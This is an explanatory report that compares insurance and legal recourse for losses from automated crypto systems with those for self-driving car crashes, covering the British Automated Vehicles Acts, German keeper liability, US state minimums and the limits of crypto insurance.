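# Insurance and recourse for losses caused by automated financial systems: cryptocurrency compared with self-driving cars

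## What can a person claim when an automated system causes a loss?

Recourse means any way for someone who has suffered a loss to get money or property back, whether through insurance, a lawsuit, a court order, or a fund. Governments and insurers developed these options for road accidents during the twentieth century, with human drivers in mind. Several countries have since adapted them to automated vehicles, which can drive themselves in at least some conditions without a human controlling or watching them. Crypto assets such as bitcoin are newer. Their owners hold and transfer them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep, and software now moves large amounts of them without anyone approving each payment. When that software loses somebody's money, it is often unclear whether anyone has to compensate the owner.

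Two invented cases illustrate the basic ideas. In one, a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane and breaks the leg of a cyclist who had no dealings with the taxi company. The losses are the injury, some weeks of wages, medical bills and a bent bicycle. Nobody was driving, but a company put the car on the road, chose where it could operate and can withdraw it. Nobody can undo the crash, so the cyclist has to be compensated with money.

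The other loss happens on a blockchain. A saver deposits money in a smart contract, a program that holds or moves assets automatically when its conditions are met, and the program pays the deposit to a stranger. The saver has lost only money. It is less clear here who has control, because the developers who wrote the program may or may not have kept the power to change it. This loss is easier to repair in principle, since the stranger could send back exactly what the saver lost, but nobody except the stranger can make that happen.

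### Fault, defects and insurance

In the United States, most collision claims rest on negligence, which means the injured person has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) explains that this inquiry normally starts with the driver. If there is no driver, the inquiry moves to the design of the car and its software.

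Product liability then becomes the main route. It makes a commercial seller pay for injuries caused by a defect in a product's design, its manufacture or the information that comes with it. Lawyers class it as strict liability, which means a duty to pay for harm without proof that anyone was careless. But the cyclist still has to prove the defect, and arguments about design defects tend to come back to whether the design was reasonable. A purer form of strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, where whoever carries on the activity pays for foreseeable harm, however careful they were.

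Even establishing what happened can be difficult. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into the front of a stationary robotaxi, according to the crash report by the taxi's operator, Waymo. The Machine Record reproduces the report in *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The cyclist went to hospital with serious injuries. The robotaxi was driving itself at the time, but if Waymo's account is right, the obvious defendant is the driver of the other car.

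Insurance can pay the victim before those disputes are settled. Lior (2023), in *Innovating Liability*, distinguishes two kinds of policy. First-party insurance pays for the policyholder's own loss, as the cyclist's medical cover does. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to people harmed, as the taxi company's motor policy does. If the medical insurer pays the hospital, it may then seek the money from the taxi company through a recovery claim, which lawyers often call subrogation. For automated vehicles, Great Britain requires the motor insurer to compensate the victim first and lets it pursue whoever was responsible afterwards.

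In principle the saver could benefit from the same kinds of policy, either theft cover on the deposit or liability insurance that the developers had bought. But an insurer that paid the saver would then have a claim against a stranger it can't identify. Because that claim is worth very little, the insurer has to charge more for the policy.

Lior argues that insurance gets money promptly to the victims of a new technology, before the liability rules are settled, though this happened slowly with cars, Lior's most intuitive example. Early cars injured large numbers of people who received little compensation. In 1932 an American reform proposal, the Columbia Plan, called for every car owner to buy liability insurance, and today 49 states and the District of Columbia require it. Victims could count on drivers being insured because legislatures made insurance compulsory, which they couldn't have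 done if it had been voluntary.

### When only money is missing

The kind of loss is a further problem for the saver. Farnsworth (2016), in *The Economic Loss Rule*, defines pure economic loss as "a loss of money and nothing else", and gives a vanished investment as a typical example. People injured by an exploding toaster can sue the seller in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs outside contract, but a buyer whose toaster merely fails to make toast has to rely on the contract of sale.

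Lawyers disagree about how broadly tort law bars claims for pure economic loss. *Keep it Simple*, an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, starts from the premise that tort law, in the United States and around the world, generally does not compensate pure economic loss caused by carelessness. Farnsworth, who led the drafting of the American Law Institute's restatement of this area, thinks this broad rule has too many exceptions to be useful. For example, clients can sue their lawyers and accountants for lost money. Farnsworth's narrower rule bars a tort claim when the carelessness occurred in negotiating or performing a contract.

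The two main reasons to limit claims for financial loss are that people who have a contract can divide the risk between themselves, and that a single careless act can cause financial losses with no natural limit. Farnsworth rejects the idea that money simply matters less than physical safety, since a ruinous financial loss can be far worse than a minor injury.

What the saver can claim depends largely on whether there is a contract and who the other party is. If a company runs the program under terms of service, those terms, including any enforceable disclaimer of liability, will mostly govern the claim. If nobody runs the program, there may be no contract to sue on, and the saver would have to sue in tort, where the outcome is hard to predict.

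### Why a confirmed transfer has no built-in reversal

A private key is the secret number that authorises transfers of a crypto asset. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compares the private key to a password and the matching public key to an email address to which other people can send assets. A crypto wallet stores the keys, while the assets exist only as entries on the ledger.

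To make a payment, the owner's wallet signs an instruction with the private key. Computers on the network check that the signature is valid and that the owner has the assets to spend. They then add the transfer to the ledger, and later entries build on it.

Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency asset can move it, whether or not the owner meant to pay, so a thief's transfer looks just like the owner's. A smart contract releases assets when the conditions in its code are met, even if the programmer wrote the wrong conditions. There is no back office, as there is at a bank, to cancel a bad entry. The ordinary way to reverse a confirmed transfer is to make a new one in the opposite direction, which takes the recipient's key. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) makes the same point about AI agents, which are AI systems that can make payments on someone's behalf without approval of each one.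 Once an agent has sent the money, there is "no undo button".

Many people would rather not look after their own private keys, so they use a custodian, a firm such as an exchange that holds keys for its customers. The SEC bulletin warns that customers may lose access to their assets if the custodian goes bankrupt, shuts down or is hacked. But the custodian records customers' balances in its own books, so it can correct them.

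In February 2026 the South Korean exchange Bithumb mistakenly credited users with 620,000 bitcoin, then worth around $43 billion, and some of them sold. In August a Seoul court ordered one user to return the proceeds in a case over roughly 194 million won ($140,513), according to The Block's *Bithumb wins lawsuit over proceeds from 620,000 BTC fat-finger error* (2026). Bithumb could get this order because it knew whom to sue, so a court may still be able to help when a transaction can't be reversed. The saver is in a worse position than Bithumb mainly because nobody can name the recipient.

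### Error, attack and bad instructions

The program may have paid a stranger because it had a bug or a wrong setting, because an outsider attacked it, or because the saver typed in the wrong address. People often fail to distinguish these causes, but whom the saver could sue depends on which one it was. If the saver typed in the wrong address, there may be no one to sue.

Aave, a lending platform made of smart contracts, suffered a fairly pure system error on 10 March 2026, with no hack involved. Borrowers on Aave pledge assets as security, and if the security's value falls too low, the program lets outsiders pay off debt and take the security at a discount. Two linked settings in a price feed went out of sync, and the feed undervalued one token by about 2.85%. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that the program wrongly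 sold off about $26 million of security from 34 accounts.

The borrowers' net loss was much smaller than the headline figure, because the sales also paid down their debts. TokenLogic (2026), a firm that works for Aave, put it at about 513 ether, or roughly $1 million at the prices the reports imply. In *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, it proposed that Aave's treasury refund the borrowers, since they "bear no responsibility" for the error. One reply supported the refund but demanded that the contractor behind the faulty setting repay the treasury afterwards. A motor insurer does much the same when it pays a victim and then brings a recovery claim. But unlike a claim on an insurance policy, the refund depended on a vote, and TokenLogic argued for it on grounds of fairness and trust in the platform.

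A legislature could turn that sort of goodwill into a legal right. After the Bithumb mistake, South Korea's Financial Services Commission said pending legislation would make crypto firms strictly liable for users' losses from errors in the firms' data-processing systems (*FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts*, 2026).

Two days after Aave's pricing error, a user lost money in a different way, by swapping $50.4 million of one token for about $36,000 of another. The user had ticked a box to accept a warning that the trade would move the price by 99.9%. The last leg of the trade went through a pool that held only about $73,000. Aave set aside its $110,368 fee for the user to collect.

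The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) reports that CoW Swap, the service that carried out the trade, found that an outdated limit in its own software had rejected much better quotes. Those quotes would have returned perhaps $5 million to $6 million of the $50 million lost. On these figures, the user's instruction accounts for most of the loss and the software for roughly 10% to 12%, which is still enough to be worth suing over.

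Attacks cause the largest losses. The analytics firm Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion in crypto thefts from January to early December 2025, and a single theft from the exchange Bybit made up around 44% of that (The Block, *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*, 2025). The FBI quickly blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft (Fortune, 2025). The FBI has also blamed North Korea for stealing more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to Radcliffe (2026), in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*.

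The law on car crashes, by contrast, developed mainly to deal with error. Weil and colleagues expect most harm from automated vehicles to come from capability failures, in which the system isn't good enough for the situation it is in. They think misuse is unlikely because users have few ways to instruct the cars. When a capability failure causes the harm, liability tends to fall on a manufacturer or developer, which a claimant can usually find and which is often insured.

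When someone deliberately misuses a system, liability falls on that person, who may have no assets within a court's reach. Weil and colleagues have terrorists in mind, but the point also applies to a state-backed hacking group. After a theft, the thief owes the saver the money, but the saver can't collect it. Rules modelled on crash law might therefore deal quite well with something like Aave's pricing error but do little about the biggest thefts, unless they made someone other than the thief pay.

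### Strangers and users

People who lose money through an automated crypto system have usually chosen to use it, while victims of self-driving car crashes usually have no prior relationship with the system that harmed them. That difference probably matters more than any technical difference between cars and blockchains.

The cyclist agreed to nothing, had no chance to check the taxi company's insurance, and could have avoided the risk only by staying off the road. That is a strong reason for a legislature to require whoever puts the car on the road to carry insurance. The saver picked the program, may have accepted its terms and warnings, and probably hoped for a return, so it seems fair to expect the saver to check some things first. In its bulletin, the SEC tells investors to find out whether a custodian has insurance for loss or theft, and to make sure they understand its terms. It is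 harder to say how much checking is fair to expect. Few savers can read a smart contract's code, and the borrowers in Aave's pricing error could hardly have protected themselves by reading more carefully.

The distinction also has exceptions. A passenger in the driverless taxi is a user too and has probably accepted the company's terms, but an injured passenger isn't limited to claims under the contract. Farnsworth gives the example of a mover who drops a box on a customer's foot. The customer can sue in tort despite the contract, unless it contains an enforceable disclaimer. Strangers can't always recover either. If a trucker carelessly destroys a bridge, a restaurant on the far side that loses business generally can't recover from the trucker. The saver has no physical injury and, unlike the cyclist, was using the system, so has to rely mainly on whatever contract, policy or goodwill came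 with the deposit.

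## Who pays when a self-driving car causes a crash?

Britain's rule that the motor insurer pays first comes from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Parliament passed well before anyone could hail a driverless taxi there. The relevant part has been in force since 21 April 2021, but probably no one has been paid under it. It applies only to vehicles on an official list, and the government had not published the list by February 2026, according to *Liability to Licensing* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

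Parliament acted early because the ordinary rules depend on there being a driver. According to Morgan's *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, a crash victim in England alleges that a driver was careless, and the driver's compulsory insurance pays. Judges have set the standard so high that a learner has to drive as well as an experienced motorist. Most claims are small, and insurers settle them by rules of thumb, without experts. Without a driver, only the harder claims against carmakers and programmers remain, and the expert evidence for a claim over a broken leg and a bent bicycle could cost more than the claim is worth.

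*Pathway to driverless cars* describes the government's original proposal, which was to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover product liability. An insurer would then have covered the manufacturer's liability, but that change alone wouldn't have removed the victim's need to prove a defect. The 2018 Act instead makes the motor insurer directly liable.

### When the insurer has to pay

Section 2 of the 2018 Act makes the insurer liable when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place, and somebody suffers damage as a result. The victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the car was defective, and the car need only have partly caused the accident. The insurer can't exclude this liability from the policy, except in some cases where an insured person has altered or neglected the software.

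The rule also protects people inside the car. Browne (2024), then the minister responsible, explained in a letter to an MP that a person sitting at the controls while the car drives itself will usually count as a victim and so be compensated for injuries, even if the policy provides only the compulsory minimum cover. That cover pays nothing for the injuries of a human driver who carelessly hits a wall.

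Under the Act, a car counts as driving itself only in a mode where nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Morgan concludes that this excludes systems that rely on human supervision, and thinks the Act is arguably too narrow as a result. The supervisor of such a car may have done nothing wrong, since people react more slowly when they are watching a car than when they are driving it. If so, the victim has to sue the manufacturer, as the claimants did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American case about a driver-assistance system.

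Cars will also switch between human and automated driving during a journey. The law requires a single policy to cover both modes, to stop two insurers from each blaming the other's customer. Browne says the victim claims against the same insurer either way. But if a human was driving, the victim still has to prove carelessness, so Morgan expects some insurers to argue that the car was not driving itself, especially when the crash happened during a handover.

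"Damage" means death, personal injury and damage to property, excluding the automated vehicle, goods it carries for payment, and property in the insured person's custody or control. The Act caps liability for property damage at £1.2 million per accident but sets no limit for injuries. Lost wages count if they result from an injury, but a passenger who misses a business deal because a taxi gets stuck at a junction can't claim under section 2. The law is usually reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, and Parliament kept to that approach. Without a new definition of damage, a version of section 2 for crypto would therefore probably pay savers nothing.

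### A worked example

Suppose that a driverless car hits a cyclist, whose injuries and lost earnings come to £400,000. The cyclist was riding at night without lights, and a court decides that this makes the cyclist 25% to blame. Section 3 of the 2018 Act reduces the payment by the same share as in an ordinary claim:

£400,000 × (1 − 0.25) = £300,000

The insurer pays £300,000, and the cyclist bears the other £100,000. The court has to compare the cyclist's conduct with the car's to set the cyclist's share at 25%. Since a car can't be careless, the Act tells courts to treat the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. Morgan worries that this brings human standards of driving back into a system that was meant to do without them. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, decided to wait and see how courts apply this section of the Act.

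Section 3 also has an all-or-nothing rule for the person in charge of the car. If the accident was wholly due to that person's carelessness in letting the car drive itself when it wasn't appropriate, such as in conditions it couldn't handle, the insurer owes that person nothing but still has to pay the cyclist.

Section 5 then lets the insurer claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, to the extent of that liability, once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes. If the manufacturer is liable for a defect in the car, the insurer can claim up to £300,000 from it rather than the full £400,000, because the cyclist's share of the blame would also have reduced the cyclist's own claim against the manufacturer.

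The insurer can't profit this way. Suppose the cyclist had wanted the money quickly and settled for £270,000, and the insurer later recovered £300,000 from the manufacturer. The insurer would owe the cyclist the extra £30,000. Together, the insurer and the cyclist can never collect more from the manufacturer than it originally owed the cyclist.

### Can the insurer really get its money back?

In many cases the insurer probably can't recover its payout from the manufacturer. It can recover only if the injured person would have had a claim against the manufacturer, and Parliament didn't change the product liability law that governs such claims. Morgan lists the obstacles in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's main product liability statute. The Act covers "goods or electricity", so it is doubtful whether it covers an update that the car downloads. The defect must have been present when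 the manufacturer supplied the product, which is hard to apply to software that keeps changing. The manufacturer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The EU has a new product liability directive, but it doesn't change the British statute.

Morgan expects that, without reform, the insurer will bear the loss in most crashes that the car itself causes. In the worked example, motorists and taxi companies would then pay the £300,000 through their premiums. The recovery claim works much better when another human driver was at fault, because the insurer can then use the ordinary law of negligence.

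Even so, it makes sense to give the product claim to an insurer. An insurer sees many crashes involving the same model, can afford experts, and can pursue a strong test case even if that case alone would cost more than it recovers. It can also charge more to insure a car with a bad record, or refuse to insure it, which gives the manufacturer a reason to cooperate. But some insurers will have business ties with manufacturers and may not want to sue them.

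Insurers will also need data from the car. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* says insurers will mainly want to know whether the automated system was on, whether it had asked a human to take over, and how the car responded. The Law Commission and its Scottish counterpart recommended a legal duty to disclose such data to insurers, and proposed keeping it for 39 months, which covers the three years an injured person normally has to sue plus three months to retrieve the data. The government accepted the disclosure duty in principle but was still considering whether and how to impose it.

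### Altered and outdated software

Section 4 of the 2018 Act allows a policy to exclude or limit the insurer's liability for an insured person's own injuries in two situations. In the first, the accident was a direct result of software changes that the policy prohibits, and the insured person made them or knew about them. In the second, the insured person failed to install an update that they knew, or ought reasonably to have known, was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical only if the car would be unsafe to use without it.

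These exclusions don't affect the cyclist. The insurer must pay an outside victim in full and may then recover the money from the insured person responsible, as far as the policy allows. An owner who ignores a critical update could therefore owe the insurer £300,000 if the policy is that strict.

Morgan thinks the update rule is too harsh on insured people who are themselves injured. A policy may deny any compensation both to an owner who deliberately blocks updates and to one whose car misses them because it is kept in a rural garage with a poor signal. Morgan would instead reduce the payment according to how much the person was to blame. This seems right, particularly since driverless cars could be most useful to people with disabilities, some of whom may find it hard to keep track of software notices.

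### What the 2024 Act adds

The 2018 Act settles who pays the victim. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers two matters that the earlier Act largely leaves open: which companies may put these cars on the road and what they must do afterwards. The government will authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally, and authorisation will replace the list in the 2018 Act. Parliament must first approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

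Every authorised vehicle will have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for keeping the vehicle up to standard. If nobody in the car has to be ready to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. Both the entity and the operator must be of good repute and good financial standing. A public register will name the entity for each authorisation, so an insurer with a recovery claim will know whom to approach first.

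The official notes to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 describe the company that acts as a vehicle's self-driving entity as assuming liability for the way the vehicle drives. This liability is mostly to the regulator, which can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The scheme does not make the company automatically liable to repay the insurer, which still has to prove a defect or carelessness.

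The public has one new way to get money directly. Section 35 lets the government issue a "redress notice" when a company has broken a regulatory requirement, or its car has committed a traffic infraction, and road users have suffered "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" as a result. If the notice orders the company to pay someone, that person can collect the sum as a debt. That list of harms is much broader than the 2018 Act's definition of damage, and it seems to include purely financial loss. But the government decides whether to issue a notice, so road users can't count on one.

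Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the car and in a position to take control but isn't controlling it. This person commits no offence arising from the way the car drives, such as running a red light. The immunity ends if the car has signalled the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. The person also loses it by deliberately interfering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, a badly parked car that the person chooses to leave, or the driver's condition or qualifications, so it may not protect someone who has been drinking.

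This is an immunity from criminal offences and penalty charges. It doesn't decide who compensates the cyclist, which remains a matter for the insurer.

### Which rules are in force?

Most of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still depends on regulations that have not been made. The official text, up to date to 11 June 2026, marks all of Part 1 as not in force, including the authorisation scheme, the operator licences and the redress notices. The government published draft safety principles for consultation that month in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

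| Rule | Position in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Insurer pays the victim first | In force since April 2021, but only for listed vehicles, and there was no list by February 2026 |
| Authorisation, operator licences, redress notices | Not in force in June 2026; expected in the second half of 2027 |
| Immunity for the user-in-charge | No practical effect until the government authorises a vehicle |
| Tampering offence extended to driving software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
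| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |
| Limits on marketing a car as "self-driving" | Start on 7 January 2027 |

Regulations still have to specify what self-driving entities and operators must do, including what data they must share. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* asked for evidence on these questions, including insurance. The government had not published its response by late July 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

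Passenger permits are the part of the 2024 Act most likely to matter soon. They let a company carry passengers in automated vehicles without complying with ordinary taxi law, provided the local licensing authority consents. London's first robotaxi service, which runs Wayve's cars on Uber, didn't use one. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so the law requires a human on board. If one of these cars hit a cyclist today, the claim would most likely start with that human's driving or supervision, much as it would after any other crash.

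A permit also doesn't put a car on the list in the 2018 Act. In May 2026, the government invited applications for a pilot of self-driving passenger services. If it let a driverless car carry passengers without listing the car first, an injured cyclist would have no insurer-first claim and would again have to find a careless company or a defect. The government could easily avoid this by listing the car.

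### If the car is uninsured

Section 2 of the 2018 Act makes the owner of an uninsured vehicle pay in place of the insurer, but only if the law exempts the vehicle from compulsory insurance. These vehicles belong to certain public bodies or are in the public service of the Crown. If a private owner lets the policy lapse, section 2 makes nobody liable. Morgan reads the section as applying to uninsured owners generally, which is broader than the text.

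After an ordinary crash with an uninsured driver, the victim can turn to the Motor Insurers' Bureau, a fund of last resort that insurers pay for. When Morgan wrote, shortly before Parliament passed the 2024 Act, the Bureau had no agreement to cover uninsured automated vehicles, though it was apparently negotiating one. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission discussed uninsured vehicles in their consultations, but the 2024 Act doesn't extend section 2 to private owners without a policy. Unless the Bureau has since agreed to cover these cars, a victim would have to prove that the owner was careless or that the car was defective, and hope that the defendant could pay.

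Licensing should make uninsured driverless taxis rare because, according to Browne, the operator's licence can specify who has to insure the vehicle. A privately owned car with a lapsed policy is the more likely problem.

### If someone has hacked the car

It is harder to say who pays when a car is hacked, because the 2018 Act doesn't mention hacking. Section 2 applies to an "accident", and Morgan finds it unclear whether that includes a crash that a hacker causes on purpose. If courts read the word as they do for conventional vehicles, it may well include deliberate harm. The insurer would then have to pay the victim and could claim against the hacker, though such a claim is usually worth little, or against a manufacturer whose security was poor.

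A further difficulty arises if the hacker steers the car remotely. A vehicle is driving itself only when no individual is controlling it, and a hacker is an individual. On a literal reading, the insurer would be liable if the hacker had corrupted the software and let the car drive, but perhaps not if the hacker had steered it remotely. It would be odd for the cyclist's compensation to depend on this difference.

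The 2024 Act could add to the uncertainty. Section 2 now requires only that the vehicle was insured. Once the Act's amendments take effect, it will require that an insured person was using the vehicle at the time, and it isn't obvious who is "using" a car that an intruder has set in motion.

If the hacker got in because the owner had ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer may be able to recover from the owner under section 4. Criminal law has changed a little faster than compensation law. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered the software that controls its motion. This change helps to punish the hacker but doesn't compensate the cyclist.

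### Germany makes the keeper liable

In Germany, section 7 of the Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle, roughly the person who runs it and bears its costs, strictly liable for injury and property damage that arise from its operation. German law has had a rule of this kind since 1909. It applies whether a human or a computer is driving, so legislators didn't have to create a new category of defendant for automated vehicles. Keepers must carry insurance for this liability, and victims can claim directly against the insurer.

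The main exception is force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event that nobody could have guarded against. If someone uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent, that person is liable in the keeper's place, unless the keeper's fault made that use possible. Lawmakers wrote this rule for joyriders, but lawyers could try to apply it to hackers.

In Germany, Section 12 of the same Act limits what a keeper has to pay without fault to €5 million per accident for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. Where an automated driving function causes the harm, the limits double to €10 million and €2 million. The injury limits matter mainly in crashes that hurt many people, and the cyclist's injury claim in the worked example would be far below either one. A victim who can prove fault can claim more than the limits under the general law.

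The cyclist would probably get much the same result in Britain and Germany, with a motor insurer paying first and pursuing the manufacturer later. The important difference is that in Germany the cyclist also has a strict liability claim after a crash with a human driver.

### The United States relies on lawsuits and state minimums

American states mostly require a company to have enough insurance and leave the victim to establish liability under ordinary negligence or product liability law. Section 38750 of California's Vehicle Code requires a manufacturer to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or self-insurance before it tests or deploys an autonomous vehicle. Section 627.749 of the Florida Statutes requires at least $1 million of liability cover for a fully autonomous vehicle on a ride-hailing network. Section 545.454 of the Texas Transportation Code requires only the cover required for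 ordinary cars, which is $30,000 for one person's injuries.

These minimums set how much money must be available, but they don't force an insurer to pay. A liability insurer in California can refuse to pay until the victim has shown that the company is liable, even if the company has $5 million of cover. In Texas, a serious injury would use up the minimum almost immediately. Large robotaxi companies can pay far more than the minimum from their own funds, so a low minimum is probably a greater risk to victims when the defendant is a small operator or a private owner.

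Federal law regulates how vehicles are built and leaves compensation largely to the states. Meeting a federal safety standard doesn't protect a manufacturer from an ordinary injury claim. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have set national rules for the design and performance of automated vehicles, but the Senate never passed it. The bill would have kept injury lawsuits under state law, without adding a British-style duty for insurers to pay first.

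### Does the British Act favour the wrong victims?

Morgan objects that the 2018 Act treats people differently according to the technology that hurt them. Suppose a human driver hits one cyclist and an automated car hits another, causing the same injury, and both vehicles moved in the same way, with all the care anyone could expect. The insurer compensates the cyclist hit by the automated car, but the other cyclist gets nothing because the driver wasn't careless.

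The gap may be wider still for psychiatric harm. A bystander traumatised by watching an ordinary crash can usually claim only if they have a close tie of love and affection with someone involved in it. The 2018 Act doesn't appear to impose that restriction, so a stranger who watched an automated car crash might be able to claim. Parliament doesn't seem to have noticed this effect. Victims of automated cars are worse off in one respect, because they have three years to claim for property damage, while other victims have six.

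Morgan's principle of "tech-impartiality" holds that if two technologies are equally dangerous, the law of civil wrongs shouldn't encourage or discourage either of them. Strict liability for automated cars alone makes them more expensive to run than equally safe human-driven cars, and so may slow their adoption. If automated cars turn out to be safer, this delay could lead to more deaths.

The Act spares victims a product liability suit. Before it, a person hit by a driverless car would have had a harder claim to prove than a person hit by a human driver, and no compulsory insurance to cover it. Parliament wanted to keep these victims within the motor insurance system. That is a good reason to compensate them, but it doesn't explain why they should get more than other victims.

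Strict liability is cheaper to apply than the alternative Parliament could have chosen, which was to make the insurer pay only when an automated car drove less carefully than a careful human would. That standard would have treated the two cyclists alike, but it would also have brought back arguments about what the car should have done, along with some of the expert evidence that makes small claims too expensive to bring. Courts already expect so much of human drivers that the two standards may give different results in fairly few crashes.

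Morgan would rather remove the difference by considering strict liability for human drivers too, which is close to what Germany has. This is the most convincing answer, because at present, when a careful driver breaks someone's leg and the law finds no fault, the injured person bears the cost. Strict liability for both would also solve a practical problem that will become more common as automated cars spread. When a car hits someone and drives off, the victim may not know whether a person or a computer was driving, and under the current rules the victim needs to know this before choosing which claim to bring.

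## What does insurance for crypto assets pay, and where does it stop?

Under the British rules, a cyclist hit by a listed driverless car can claim directly from the car's insurer, but customers of a crypto exchange can rarely claim from the exchange's insurer. Most crypto insurance protects the firm that buys it, by covering part of the firm's own losses or helping it pay people who sue it. A customer usually benefits only if the firm passes the money on.

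Lavoie's *A Cryptocurrency Orientation for Property Insurance Professionals* traces crypto insurance to 2014, when the Great American Insurance Company began adding bitcoin to crime policies for businesses. It is still a niche business, according to *Binance's $6.3 bil. hack* (2026), a Reuters explainer reprinted in The Korea Times. Most sellers are specialist insurers in Bermuda and at Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of insurers share large risks.

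### The policies a crypto firm can buy

| Policy | Whom it insures | What it typically pays for | Does it pay for stolen coins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | The firm | Theft and fraud by outsiders or staff | Only if the insurer has agreed to include crypto |
| Cyber | The firm | Investigating a breach, notifying customers, legal costs, lost revenue | Usually not |
| Errors and omissions | The firm, against other people's claims | Liability for faulty software or services | Only if the firm is legally liable for them |
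| Directors and officers | The firm's executives | Lawsuits against them | Not directly |
| Custody, or "specie" | The firm that holds the keys | Loss or theft of keys in secure offline storage | Yes, within those conditions |

Errors and omissions insurance is the closest of these to a driverless taxi's liability policy, and some versions cover software bugs and smart contract failures. The contractor behind Aave's faulty price setting might have had such a policy, but it would have paid the borrowers only if the contractor owed them compensation. That is hard to establish when the loss is purely financial and the two sides have no contract.

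Directors and officers insurance helps a customer even less directly. It may pay if the customer sues an executive and wins, but the executive's legal costs often reduce the amount available to the customer.

### Why ordinary policies leave out the coins

Insurers designed crime policies for cash, securities and precious metals. Bitcoin doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so most standard crime policies don't cover it. A firm that wants cover for crypto has to buy a policy that expressly includes it.

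Cyber insurance pays for the consequences of a breach, such as the cost of investigators and revenue lost while systems are down, but generally not for funds stolen during the breach. The law firm Reed Smith explains that cyber policies typically exclude the loss of "money" or "securities". In principle, an exchange's crime insurer could therefore argue that crypto isn't money or securities while its cyber insurer argues that it is.

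Coverage can also depend on who moved the coins. According to the Reuters explainer, a theft by an outsider with stolen login details may fall under a different policy from a deliberate transfer by an employee. That distinction is hard to apply when an outsider operates an employee's computer.

Custody insurance can cover crypto in cold storage but usually excludes theft from hot wallets, according to Christopher Keegan of the insurance broker Brown & Brown, cited in the Korean news report *바이낸스, 63억 달러 털렸는데 사이버 보험은 없었다…자체 자금으로 95% 메웠다* (채, 2026). Exchanges keep some assets in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet, so that withdrawals can go out quickly. They keep others in cold storage, where the keys are offline and the assets are harder to steal.

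Customers can easily misunderstand what it means for a custodian to be "insured". In 2019 an underwriter on a policy held by the custodian BitGo wrote to brokers to correct the impression that the policy covered attacks on online wallets. It "absolutely does NOT provide any cover for remote 'third party hacks'", said the email, which was quoted in a CoinDesk story that Cryptonewz (2019) reposted. The policy covered storage devices in a secure place, much like insurance for gold bars in a vault. It paid nothing if a key leaked while BitGo was creating it, transporting it or using it to make a payment.

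Firms can insure crypto in hot wallets, but it costs more than insuring crypto in cold storage. DeVries, Cohen-Nowak and Perez report an estimate from 2019 that annual premiums were 3% to 5% of the insured assets for hot wallets, 0.8% to 1.2% for cold storage, and less than 0.5% for an ordinary crime policy. At 5%, an insurer would break even before expenses if it expected to pay out the full insured amount once every 20 years. These prices are too old to treat as current, but the large gap between hot and cold storage makes sense.

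Some insurers now advertise broader protection. Relm Insurance's *Insurance Coverage for Crypto* describes custody insurance for both hot and cold wallets. But a marketing page is weak evidence of what a policy would pay after a theft, because the limits and exclusions are in the contract.

### Limits, deductibles and price changes

Even when a policy covers the theft, it has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay, and usually a deductible, which is the first part of the loss that the firm has to bear. Suppose an exchange has a crime policy with a $50 million limit and a $5 million deductible, and the limit applies to losses above the deductible. Then:

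payment = the smaller of the limit and (loss − deductible)

Suppose an exchange's insurer would pay $15 million after a $20 million theft and $50 million after an $80 million theft. The exchange would have to cover the other $30 million of the larger loss itself. Many policies also have lower limits, called sublimits, for particular risks. If this policy paid at most $10 million for thefts from hot wallets, and the $80 million was stolen from a hot wallet, the exchange would have to cover $70 million.

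Price changes can widen the gap because policies commonly exclude losses from changes in value, while the exchange generally owes its customers coins. If coins worth $80 million were stolen and their price rose by 25% before the exchange replaced them, replacing them would cost $100 million, but the insurer's payment would probably not rise.

Insurance limits are small compared with what large exchanges hold. Coinbase, a large American exchange, has long disclosed a crime policy that covers its hot wallets up to $255 million, according to CryptoSlate's *The trick big crypto exchanges are using to mitigate hacks*.

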